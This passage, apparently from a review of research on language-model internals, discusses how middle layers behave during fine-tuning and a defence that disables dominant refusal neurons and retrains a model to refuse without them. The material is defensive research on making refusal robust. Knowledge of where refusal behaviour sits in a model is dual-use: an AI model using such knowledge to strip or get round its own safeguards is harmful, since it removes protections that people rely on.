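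The middle layers may be influential for reasons unrelated to safety. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues report that the middle layers stay relatively stable during ordinary supervised training, while the final layers are highly sensitive. Yet training only selected middle layers gave better results than using a standard adapter.

Even the neurons a model relies on for refusals may be replaceable. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a defence that switches off the dominant refusal neurons and retrains the model to refuse without them. It also switches off other neurons at random during retraining, so that refusal does not come to depend on another small group. If the remaining network can learn to refuse, as the method requires, the original neurons were important only because of how the model was first trained.
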